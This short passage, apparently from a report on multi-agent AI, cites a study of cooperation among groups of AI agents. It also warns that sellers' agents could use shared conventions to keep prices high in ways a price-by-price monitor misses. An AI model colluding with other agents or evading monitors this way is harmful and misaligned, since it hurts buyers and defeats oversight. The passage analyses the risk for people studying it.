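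Shared aims don't ensure cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of ten identical agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves. Groups using OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while those using the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%. Chirra and colleagues found that newer and more capable models wrote programs that were better partners, but the researchers had explicitly asked the models for programs that work with strangers.

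Aviation offers few methods for preventing collusion. Its rules and messages make it easier for separately designed systems to coordinate, and competing sellers' agents could use similar conventions to keep prices high. A monitor that checked each price separately might not detect the collusion.
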